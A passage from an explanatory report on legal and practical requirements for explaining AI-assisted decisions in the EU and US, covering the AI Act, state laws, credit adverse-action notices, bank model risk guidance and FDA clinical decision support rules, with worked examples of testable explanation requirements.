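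The deployer then has to explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This duty covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because the decision need not be solely automated. It may also require a less detailed explanation, since "the role of the AI system" does not obviously include how the system arrived at its output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR applies first to a fully automated refusal.

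A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses that include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) mentions. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product needs a third-party assessment.

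The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every system used in a listed sector is high-risk. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a model that processes home insurance claims falls outside it. Software that assigns billing codes to hospital notes probably falls outside both annexes. A provider may also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it has to document the argument, and an authority can overrule it. Providers cannot make this argument for systems that profile people, as resume rankers almost always do.

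These duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not mention it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

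The European Commission drew the same conclusion about its draft, which was structured the same way on this point. In slides for the member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it said that Article 86 "may already apply" but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that resume screening is on that list today. This seems the weaker reading, because the article also requires the system to be high-risk, but the Commission's slides don't bind a court.

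| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Resume ranking, credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice probably from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs third-party assessment | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Reading home insurance claims | Do not apply | Does not apply |

Article 86 gives no right to an explanation to a patient whose treatment depends on a diagnostic device (second row), although the doctor must be able to interpret the device's output.

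Older systems get a further exemption. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt. A supplier could launch a resume ranker in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 13. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but private employers keep it. The exemption may not last long for text systems, since suppliers often replace the underlying language model, which could well count as a significant change.

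The AI Act comes closest to making explainability a condition of release. Providers must have a high-risk system assessed for conformity with the Act before putting it on the market, but for hiring and credit systems they carry out the assessment themselves. An outside authority might not look at the explanations until the system is in use, when it can demand changes, impose a fine or have the system withdrawn.

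### Colorado and California

The United States has no federal equivalent that covers all sectors, although lenders have long had to give rejected customers a notice with reasons. Some states have begun to fill the gap, including Colorado, whose amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a bank will have to disclose that it uses AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

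A customer who sees the data behind a decision may still not know the reason for it. If the data is a table with ten columns, the customer can often guess. But if the system read several years of correspondence, "all the data" could be a hundred pages, and the customer would not know which sentence mattered. The right to correct errors still helps, because a customer may notice a letter that belongs to someone else. But the Colorado duty, as Crosman describes it, requires less of a bank that uses a text model than the CJEU does, since the bank need not show how the model used what it read. How much less will depend largely on how the state interprets the duty for long documents.

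California's rules come closer to the European ones. In 2025 the state's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business has to give notice before using such a system and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. On request, it must explain how it used the system's output, and explain the system's logic so that the person can understand how the system processed their information.

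These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A California employer can therefore explain the system to applicants or make sure that a recruiter understands the output well enough to overrule it, and in both cases somebody needs an explanation. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws cover, so the regulations probably matter more to employers than to banks and hospitals.

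### From a wish to a test

None of these laws is specific enough for a developer to build from, so someone has to translate "meaningful information" into requirements a team can build and check. Requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system must do, has long separated functional requirements, such as "the system flags claims", from non-functional ones, such as speed or security, which concern how well the system does it. Explainability is mostly a non-functional requirement.

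Non-functional requirements tend to start out vague. "The system must be fast" has to become something a tester can measure, such as "the system answers 95% of requests within two seconds." Explainability requirements must also be made measurable, separately for each party that asks for explanations. Explainability can conflict with other qualities, such as speed and privacy, and it's better to decide which takes priority while writing the requirement than just before release.

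For example, a home insurer might cover burst pipes but not slow leaks. A model reads each claim file and flags claims it predicts should be rejected, and a claims handler then decides. One claimant writes that a pipe under the sink burst on Sunday, and mentions a stain on the cupboard floor "since spring". The model flags the claim. The team first drafts the requirement as "Users must be able to understand why a claim was flagged." To be testable, the requirement has to name the person who asks, the question, the form of the answer, the time limit and the acceptance test. The figures below are illustrative, and an insurer would set its own.

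| Asker | Question | Form of the answer | Time limit | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Should I follow this flag? | The policy exclusion, with the passages that triggered the flag and who wrote them | On screen with the flag, within two seconds | Handlers catch at least 45 of 60 wrong flags and uphold at least 126 of 140 correct ones |
| Developer | Why does the model keep making this mistake? | Word-level contributions across all wrong flags, with the model version and the full input | Overnight | Developers find a deliberately planted fault in four out of five test models within a day |
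| Claimant | Why did you reject my claim, and what would change that? | A letter in plain language with the facts used, how they counted, and how to object | One month from the request | At least 24 of 30 lay readers can name the deciding fact and the evidence that would rebut it |

The handler's test uses 200 old claims that the model flagged and experienced adjusters later investigated fully. The adjusters found that 140 deserved rejection and 60 did not. Both thresholds are necessary, because a handler who cleared every claim would catch all 60 wrong flags, and one who upheld every flag would get all 140 correct ones right. A second group of handlers should see the flags without explanations. If they do equally well, the explanation contributes nothing to the decision, even if people like it. With only 60 wrong flags, a catch rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points,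 so an insurer that expects a small improvement would need several hundred to detect it.

This tests whether the explanation is useful, but not whether it is faithful, so the handler's requirement needs a second test, on the model itself. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for claim file *x*, and let the model flag any claim that scores at least *t*. If *E* is the set of passages that the explanation cites, then removing them should lift the flag:

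*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, but *s*(*x* without *E*) < *t*

The insurer might require this for 95% of flagged claims. It should also remove random passages of the same length and require that this rarely lifts the flag. Otherwise the flag might lift after any deletion, whether or not the model relied on the deleted text. In the example, removing the remark about the stain should lift the flag. If it doesn't, the model relied on something else, perhaps the claimant's postcode, and the reason shown to the handler is wrong.

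The developer's row differs because developers are looking for a pattern across many claims. To test the explanations, a colleague plants a fault in the training data, for example by adding the name of one plumbing firm to most of the rejected claims, and trains copies of the model on it. The team then checks whether the explanations lead someone who doesn't know about the fault to the firm's name. A handler would find a table of word contributions useless, but a developer can sort and count the entries. The developer can also wait overnight for the results, so the team can use a slower and more thorough method.

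The claimant is asking about the decision, not just the model's output. If the handler rejected the claim for another reason, a letter about the stain would give the wrong reason for the rejection, even if it described the model accurately. The letter therefore has to give the handler's reason and explain what part the flag played. The one-month limit is the GDPR's normal deadline for answering a request. The GDPR may not require the full explanation here, since a handler makes the decision, but the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that it does if handlers almost always follow the flag. The insurer should also check the letter against the model, similar to the CJEU's suggestion about different data. If the letter states that a plumber's report dating the stain to an earlier, repaired leak would change the assessment, the insurer should add such a report to the file and confirm that the flag disappears.

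The last entry the table needs is the person who can refuse the release if a test fails. Without that name, the table describes a feature in detail but does not make it a requirement. The person could be the head of claims for the handler's row, the validator for the developer's row, and the data protection officer for the claimant's row. The law protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job, but they usually need management's support to stop a launch.

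### Explanations made only for compliance

A legal duty to explain may also produce explanations meant only to satisfy the law, which help nobody. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Several feared this outcome, and one expected companies to adopt "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". The experts attributed the risk to the Act's failure to specify what counts as interpretable and to a lack of people who can use explanation tools properly.

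These were predictions, because the interviews ended in March 2025, well before any company had to comply with the two articles. Only eight of the 50 people contacted took part. But the fear is plausible, because one of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had already seen explainability become a formality. A supplier under pressure will choose the cheapest explanation that meets the requirement, and as long as nobody defines what meets it, a list of highlighted words may be enough.

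The experts mostly wanted clearer standards, preferably for each sector, and supervised trials in which companies could try out ways to comply. Clearer standards would reduce the uncertainty, but they could make the box-ticking worse if they prescribe a format. If a standard required the five most influential words for each decision, every supplier would provide five words, and a rejected applicant would learn very little. A standard that prescribed a result, for example that a typical applicant can identify an error in the decision, would be harder to satisfy with an empty explanation. It would also cost more to test, so companies would probably lobby for a prescribed format.

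The CJEU has taken the results-based approach. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the explanation had to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, so a company that sent only its algorithm would have lost despite complying in form. This approach is weak because it depends on people who persist. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Austrian customer went through two sets of proceedings over a cheap phone contract. Few rejected applicants will do that, so a supplier may reasonably expect that no court will ever test its explanations.

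Even a poor explanation can be useful if it is true, because it commits the company to a statement that the person can dispute and a court can compare with the logs. A fluent but unfaithful explanation is worse than none. The claimant with the stain, for example, might spend a month getting a plumber's report when the model had reacted to the postcode. The other routes don't reliably prevent this, since an unfaithful explanation may still satisfy a client or a busy handler. Of the people who can stop a release, the validator is best placed to catch the problem, because they have access to the model, time to run a deletion test, and no sale to lose.

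## Finance: reasons owed to customers and to model validators

A US lender that rejects an applicant must tell them why. Its model validators want to know why the model as a whole behaves as it does, so an explanation written for either group is of little use to the other. The validators' legal claim to an explanation is also much weaker than the applicant's.

### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

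The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close a credit account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a limit. The lender then sends an adverse action notice, which either contains the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them.

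Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer credit law, collected the relevant wording in a circular printed in the Federal Register (2022). A lender can't just write that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If none of the reasons on the official sample form fits, the lender can't just tick the closest one. A lender also can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the model marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the notice has to list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

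US law does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it requires less explanation than the CJEU does of European companies.

Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain their decisions. Lenders who know they must give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their position or correct a mistake. Discouraging discrimination only requires the lender to look for a true reason, but helping applicants also requires that they understand it.

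People often confuse this duty with a separate one under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The FCRA duty concerns consumer reports, which are the files that credit bureaus and similar agencies compile on individuals.

| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send the notice | Lenders | Anyone who acts on a consumer report, including landlords |
| When | After any adverse credit decision | Only if a consumer report played a part |
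| What the person learns | The specific principal reasons, or how to get them | Which agency supplied the report, and how to get a free copy of the file |
| Credit scores | A low score is not a sufficient reason | A lender that used a score must disclose it, usually with up to four key factors behind it |

A lender doesn't meet its duty under ECOA by sending the key factors behind a credit score, according to a second CFPB circular in 2023, because the score may have been only one of the things the lender considered. The FCRA notice is also easier to neglect. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, the Federal Reserve listed failures to send the notice among the top compliance violations of 2022, and many courts have held that consumers can't sue over these failures.

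### From the score to the reasons on the notice

With a traditional scorecard, the route from score to reasons is short. The card awards points for each factor and the lender approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. To find the principal reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor *j* with a benchmark:

shortfall*ⱼ* = benchmark points*ⱼ* − applicant's points*ⱼ*

The notice lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The official interpretations of Regulation B do not require a particular method but describe two acceptable benchmarks: the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the average points of all applicants. They also discourage listing more than four reasons, since a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

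Take an invented applicant with 160 points, where the pass mark is 220:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Late payments in the past year | 60 | 65 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 40 | −10 | 40 | −10 |

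Debt is the top reason with either benchmark. The second reason is time in the current job with one benchmark and late payments with the other, and the lender may lawfully send either version. So even when a model is fully transparent, "the principal reasons" depend on the choice of benchmark. But with either version, the applicant gets named factors, can check her debts and payment record, and knows roughly what to do before applying again.

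### When the model reads bank transactions

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a text model that reads the last three months of transaction descriptions from the applicant's bank account. The model rejects her application, and an attribution tool gives its highest value to the words "STAR ADVANCE" in the description of a $120 payment.

The lender could put those words on the notice. The applicant could then check the reason, in a sense, by finding the payment on her statement. But she wouldn't know what the model treated the payment as, so she couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake. She also couldn't do much about it except stop paying Star Advance, which might not help.

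A better notice would give the reason as "recent borrowing from a payday lender". If Star Advance is a driving school, she can now say so. But somebody at the lender, or another piece of software, has guessed why the phrase lowered her score. The attribution tool did not supply that reason, so it needs to be tested. The lender could replace "STAR ADVANCE" with the names of twenty payday lenders and then of twenty ordinary shops and schools, rescoring the account each time. If the score stays low with the payday lenders and recovers with the others, the stated reason is probably right.

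If the score is low only with Star Advance itself, the model has learned something about that firm's customers, which is a bigger problem for the lender. Perhaps the firm has branches in only a few neighbourhoods, and the model is using its name as a stand-in for where people live, and therefore to some extent for their race. The accurate reason would then be "you are a customer of Star Advance". A lender that would have to give that reason in a letter should withdraw the model.

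The way a lender groups phrases can also change which reason an applicant receives. Suppose the Star Advance payment lowers the score by 12 points, while forty payments to restaurants lower it by 1 point each. If the lender ranks single phrases, Star Advance is the principal reason. If it ranks categories of spending, restaurants come first, at 40 points, and Star Advance comes second. A scorecard's designers choose the categories before anyone applies, but with a text model somebody has to choose them afterwards. Lenders should at least fix the categories before release and use the same ones for everybody.

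An LLM that assesses the account could also write the notice, but its rationale may not reflect the factors the lender actually considered, which Regulation B requires the notice to state. Similarly, the CFPB noted in its 2022 circular that attribution methods only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

For credit notices, the most practical design is probably to use the text model only to extract named fields, such as "payday loans in the last 90 days", and a scorecard to make the decision. If the text model mistakes a driving school for a payday lender, the mistake will be in a field that the lender can name in the notice and the applicant can dispute.

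### The withdrawn circulars

The two CFPB circulars were the clearest official statements on how these rules apply to complex models. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm makes them hard to identify, so a lender may not use a model whose refusals it can't explain. The 2023 circular dealt with the checklist on the official sample forms, which lenders may not rely on when the listed reasons don't accurately describe the actual ones. NASCUS's *Oct. 6* reproduces the 2023 circular's question and answer.

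Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The National Consumer Law Center stresses that this was a mass withdrawal and that the CFPB did not reject the reasoning of either circular.

The withdrawal's practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because the circulars never bound lenders. They stated how the CFPB read the law, and the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations they quoted remain in force. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the notice. A lender that took the withdrawal as permission to use an unexplainable model would also risk action by state attorneys general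 and the other bank regulators, who can enforce consumer credit law too.

The CFPB no longer states explicitly that opacity is no excuse. A lender could now argue in court that a rough approximation of its model is accurate enough. The wording of the official interpretations makes that argument difficult, but the CFPB is no longer on record against it. Consumer groups would like Congress to settle the matter. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) suggests extending similar standards to AI systems that ECOA doesn't cover, as well as simple measures such as listing the variables a model considers.

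### Barr's warning about rent and employment records

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in July 2023, when he was its vice chair for supervision, that AI could lead lenders to break fair lending law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Barr highlights digital redlining risk resulting from AI tools* (2023). PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports his November 2026 warning that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still infer it from where she rents or whom she works for.

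Lenders often use such records to help people with little credit history, so avoiding them altogether would remove a way to help these applicants. But the records tend to contain a lot of text, such as addresses, landlords' names and job titles, and a text model can use all of it. The substitution test for Star Advance would work here too. If a lender changed the landlord's name or the street but kept the amounts and dates of the rent payments, the score should barely change.

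PYMNTS also notes that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. If the applicant uploaded her own bank statements, the lender has no such company to name but must still give her the principal reasons for the refusal. A model that reads a report and a bank statement as one text can easily lose this distinction. The lender therefore has to label each passage with its source before the model reads it, and keep the labels with the output.

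### Frozen accounts and money-laundering alerts

The duty to give reasons covers credit decisions, which are only some of the decisions a bank makes about its customers. When fraud software leads a bank to freeze or close a current account, ECOA generally doesn't apply, and the FCRA requires a notice only if the bank used a consumer report. Even then, the notice doesn't have to give reasons.

Many customers may be affected. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo in 2022 to pay $160 million to over a million people whose accounts it had improperly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. Many customers complain that they never learn why they lost access to their money. The Center wants Congress to extend the duty to give reasons to cover decisions about bank accounts and rental housing.

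Money laundering is a harder case because US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them, so the person who needs the explanation is the analyst who reviews the alerts. The National Consumer Law Center quotes figures published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking association. A sample of the largest banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts, which shows that analysts spend most of their time on false alarms. The banks heard back from law enforcement on a median of 4% of the reports. The police may use a report without telling the bank, so this figure doesn't establish the Institute's inference that 90 to 95% of the people reported were probably innocent.

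Explanations that cut two minutes from the work on each alert would have saved these banks over 500,000 hours. Misleading explanations could make analysts dismiss the few alerts that mattered, and these mistakes would probably go unnoticed because customers can't complain about reports that the bank never filed.

### What validators have to establish

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, also replaces a separate statement on models for detecting money laundering.

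Its central idea is still "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed. A skilled statistician whose bonus depends on the launch date can't provide it, and neither can an independent reviewer whom the head of lending ignores. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If the bank can't wait, it should explain the model's limitations to those concerned and consider controls such as restricting its use.

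Part of a validator's job is to assess conceptual soundness, that is, whether a model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. With a scorecard, the validator can check whether there is a good reason for the points given to each factor. Nobody can do that for the millions of parameters in a text model. The regulators acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be practical where evaluating the theory isn't.

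For the transaction model, an interpretability measure could be the total contribution of each spending category across 10,000 old applications. The validator would expect missed loan payments to lower scores and a regular salary to raise them, and would closely examine any effect from the names of people or places. To benchmark the model, the validator could build a simple scorecard from the same accounts and compare the decisions. If the text model refuses 300 people whom the scorecard would accept, the validator should read those files first.

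Benchmarking doesn't require anyone to explain the text model. The regulators offer it as an alternative to interpretability measures, and say only that either "may be more practical". So SR 26-2 doesn't require explainability, even for models it covers, but a validator who wants explanations can cite it as a good reason to ask for them.

The validator also compares the model's predictions with what happened (regulators call this outcomes analysis), and the bank monitors the model after release. All this applies to bought models too. A vendor may withhold the code and training data, but the bank should still understand the model's design and check its performance.

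The regulators state that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to apply to smaller banks mainly if they use many or complex models. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new text as *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

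A validator's veto therefore depends mainly on the bank's own policies, though banks may still treat the guidance as binding. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule in substance, and argues that SR 26-2 has the same structure.

### Language models outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a text classifier that produces a quantitative estimate, such as a fraud score, but not an LLM that does the same job. A bank that replaced its fraud classifier with a prompted LLM would therefore be using a less predictable system that the guidance doesn't cover.

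Coverage is less clear for mixed systems, such as one in which an LLM extracts fields from bank statements for a conventional scorecard. The scorecard is covered, and its validator should examine the quality of its inputs. A conscientious validator would conclude that the LLM needs testing too, but others could accept the extracted fields without checking them.

The regulators say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Stanley (2026), in the American Banker article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, therefore argues that banks are still obliged to manage the risks. Stanley supports leaving generative AI out of the guidance, arguing that rigidly applying the old framework to LLMs had slowed careful deployment, but objects that the regulators offered no replacement. Stanley expects examiners to ask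 banks about their testing and effective challenge for generative AI anyway.

A bank that uses an LLM can reuse most of the existing method. For example, an LLM might summarise a business borrower's correspondence for a loan officer. The summaries give the validator no score to back-test, but the validator can take a hundred old files with known problems, such as a pending lawsuit, and count how many summaries mention them. Because an LLM's answers vary, the validator should run each file several times. Each statement in a summary should also cite the letter it came from. The bank should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

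States have moved faster than federal regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The material covers the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Many state-supervised banks are small, so examiners may now ask how LLMs are tested at banks that federal guidance on models has largely passed over.

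The federal position may change as well. In April the OCC announced that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS reported that by November the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general are pressing Congress to go further. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely.

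### What underwriters and claims handlers ask for

Some AI systems also give reasons to the employee who makes the decision. In *Identifying XAI User Needs* (2024), Kim, Maathuis and colleagues studied two AI systems already in use at companies in a Dutch research project. Company A lends to businesses. Its system estimates the chance that the company will approve a credit request and shows the three factors that contributed most. Company B's system scores insurance claims for fraud risk and shows the top five factors. In both cases a person makes the final decision.

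The researchers interviewed five people about each system. They asked open questions and did not suggest what a good explanation might be. Separately, they reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations on users and listed the 30 qualities those studies measured. They then looked for needs that came up in the interviews but rarely in the studies.

Actionability was the most prominent of these. Only one of the 73 studies had measured it, yet people at both companies raised it. An engineer at Company B described investigators who understood the explanation but wanted to know what to do next. For a suspicious claim, the next step might be to call the repair shop or request the original invoice.

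People at both companies also said that the system's output was only a starting point and that employees combine it with other knowledge. At Company A, this knowledge included qualitative information about the business.

The need for a coherent narrative came up only in fraud detection. A system might list a policy that is three weeks old, a claim just under the limit for an inspection, and a repair shop that appears in two earlier claims. An investigator wants to know how these fit together, for example as a scheme run by the shop. A credit decision is closer to a checklist, and Kim and colleagues think this is why nobody at Company A asked for a narrative.

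An LLM could write a story about the scheme behind a claim in seconds, but a model that adds up risk factors does not identify a scheme. The story would be a new hypothesis, and somebody would have to label it as one. An investigator could use it, because investigators test hypotheses, but it would be unacceptable in a letter to the policyholder.

The study is small, and its evidence on fraud is second-hand because the interviewees at Company B were developers and consultants who spoke on behalf of the claims handlers. The interviewees at Company A included users. The finding that different tasks need different explanations is still convincing, because both systems offered the same kind of explanation, a short list of factors, and it suited one task much better than the other.

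### Testing outcomes instead of explaining decisions

Some people would put much less effort into explanations and more into checking results. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 150 of every 1,000 from another, and every refusal letter truthfully gives "low account balance" as the reason. A table of refusal rates would show the difference, which no applicant could discover from their own letter and an explanation of the model might not reveal. Analysts could then ask whether the difference reflects repayment or whether a fairer model would predict just as well. They wouldn't need access to the model. Because lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, a statistical analysis of outcomes may be the only way to check them, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025).

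The same reasoning applies to the bank's own safety. A model that predicts defaults badly will lose the bank money even if people can explain it well, and comparing its predictions with actual defaults will reveal the problem.

This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but outcome tests also have gaps. Loans can take years to go bad. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has the least data on the applicants with the most to complain about. And a model can do well on past cases by relying on a pattern that will soon stop holding, which an explanation might reveal before release.

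Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), recognised disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a lender can be liable for a policy that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Outcome statistics are the main evidence in such cases. The amended regulation states that ECOA provides no such liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using the doctrine and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders may still test their outcomes, and prudent ones will, but skipping these tests now carries less legal risk under ECOA. As a result, the notice giving an individual applicant the reasons for a credit denial has become more important, although it is a poor tool for finding discrimination.

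Even a perfect outcome test would not show a refused applicant why she was refused. If a lender processes 500,000 applications a year and its text model misreads one in a thousand, 500 people receive a decision based on a mistake. Their cases would shift the refusal rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and no statistical check would identify them. The applicant with the driving lessons could spot the error in a minute if the notice listed "payday loan". A validator with good outcome data often doesn't need explanations of single decisions, but the applicant does, because the lender's refusal and default rates contain nothing about her that she could correct.

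## Medicine: a basis that a clinician can review

A doctor needs the reasons for a recommendation before she decides whether to follow it, because she will answer for what happens to the patient. A refused borrower, by contrast, gets reasons after the lender has decided. The doctor can also compare the reasons with information the software didn't have, such as how the patient looks and what he tells her. Users on I10's medical project had roughly this need and wanted to see the features behind the model's decisions. In the United States, whether a professional can check a recommendation also affects whether the developer has to deal with the medical device regulator.

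### How software stays outside device regulation

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers software for diagnosis and treatment. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that definition. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

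- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

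A model that looks for fractures in an X-ray is a medical device, but one that reads the radiologist's written report on the same X-ray may not be regulated. Software that advises patients directly is still a device, however well it explains its advice.

Explainability is not strictly required to sell software in the US, but a developer whose software fails a criterion may first need clearance or approval from the FDA. Giving clinicians enough information to check each recommendation is usually cheaper and faster than FDA review, so developers have a commercial reason to explain their products. They also judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, so a weak explanation may go unnoticed until the FDA or a hospital looks closely.

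### What the FDA wants a clinician to see

To meet the requirement for independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
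- the information about this patient that bears on the recommendation, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values.

A developer may take another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation. But the FDA expects an adequate explanation of that basis even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Most of this list describes the software in general, so a developer can write it once, and only the information about the patient changes from case to case. The FDA asks for evidence, data and logic, not a number beside each word. A doctor who saw the word "cough" highlighted in dark red still wouldn't know which guideline the suggestion followed or whether the developer had tested the software on patients like hers.

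Two of the FDA's examples describe nearly identical programs. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The FDA distinguishes them by the information they give the doctor, not by their inner workings. The chemotherapy software can fall outside device regulation because it provides the full study reports, notes on the strength of each study, and the studies that best match the patient. The depression software is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

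In another example, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still counts the software as a device, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information the software took from the record or the radiologist's report. The developer doesn't tell the doctor whether it kept the validation data separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. The doctor also can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations."

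A developer could use feature attribution to find those key variables, but the doctor needs variables such as "dense breast tissue" or "previous biopsy" rather than a ranking of the words in the report.

It is much less clear what the developer of an LLM should disclose. Few developers who build on a commercial LLM could describe its training data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents her patients. They would have to rely on validation with patients from similar clinics. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance doesn't address how AI products can meet the criteria, or how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

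### Why urgent decisions don't qualify

The FDA regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, however much its developer discloses, because it holds that a professional facing such a decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, provided the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device, as is an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

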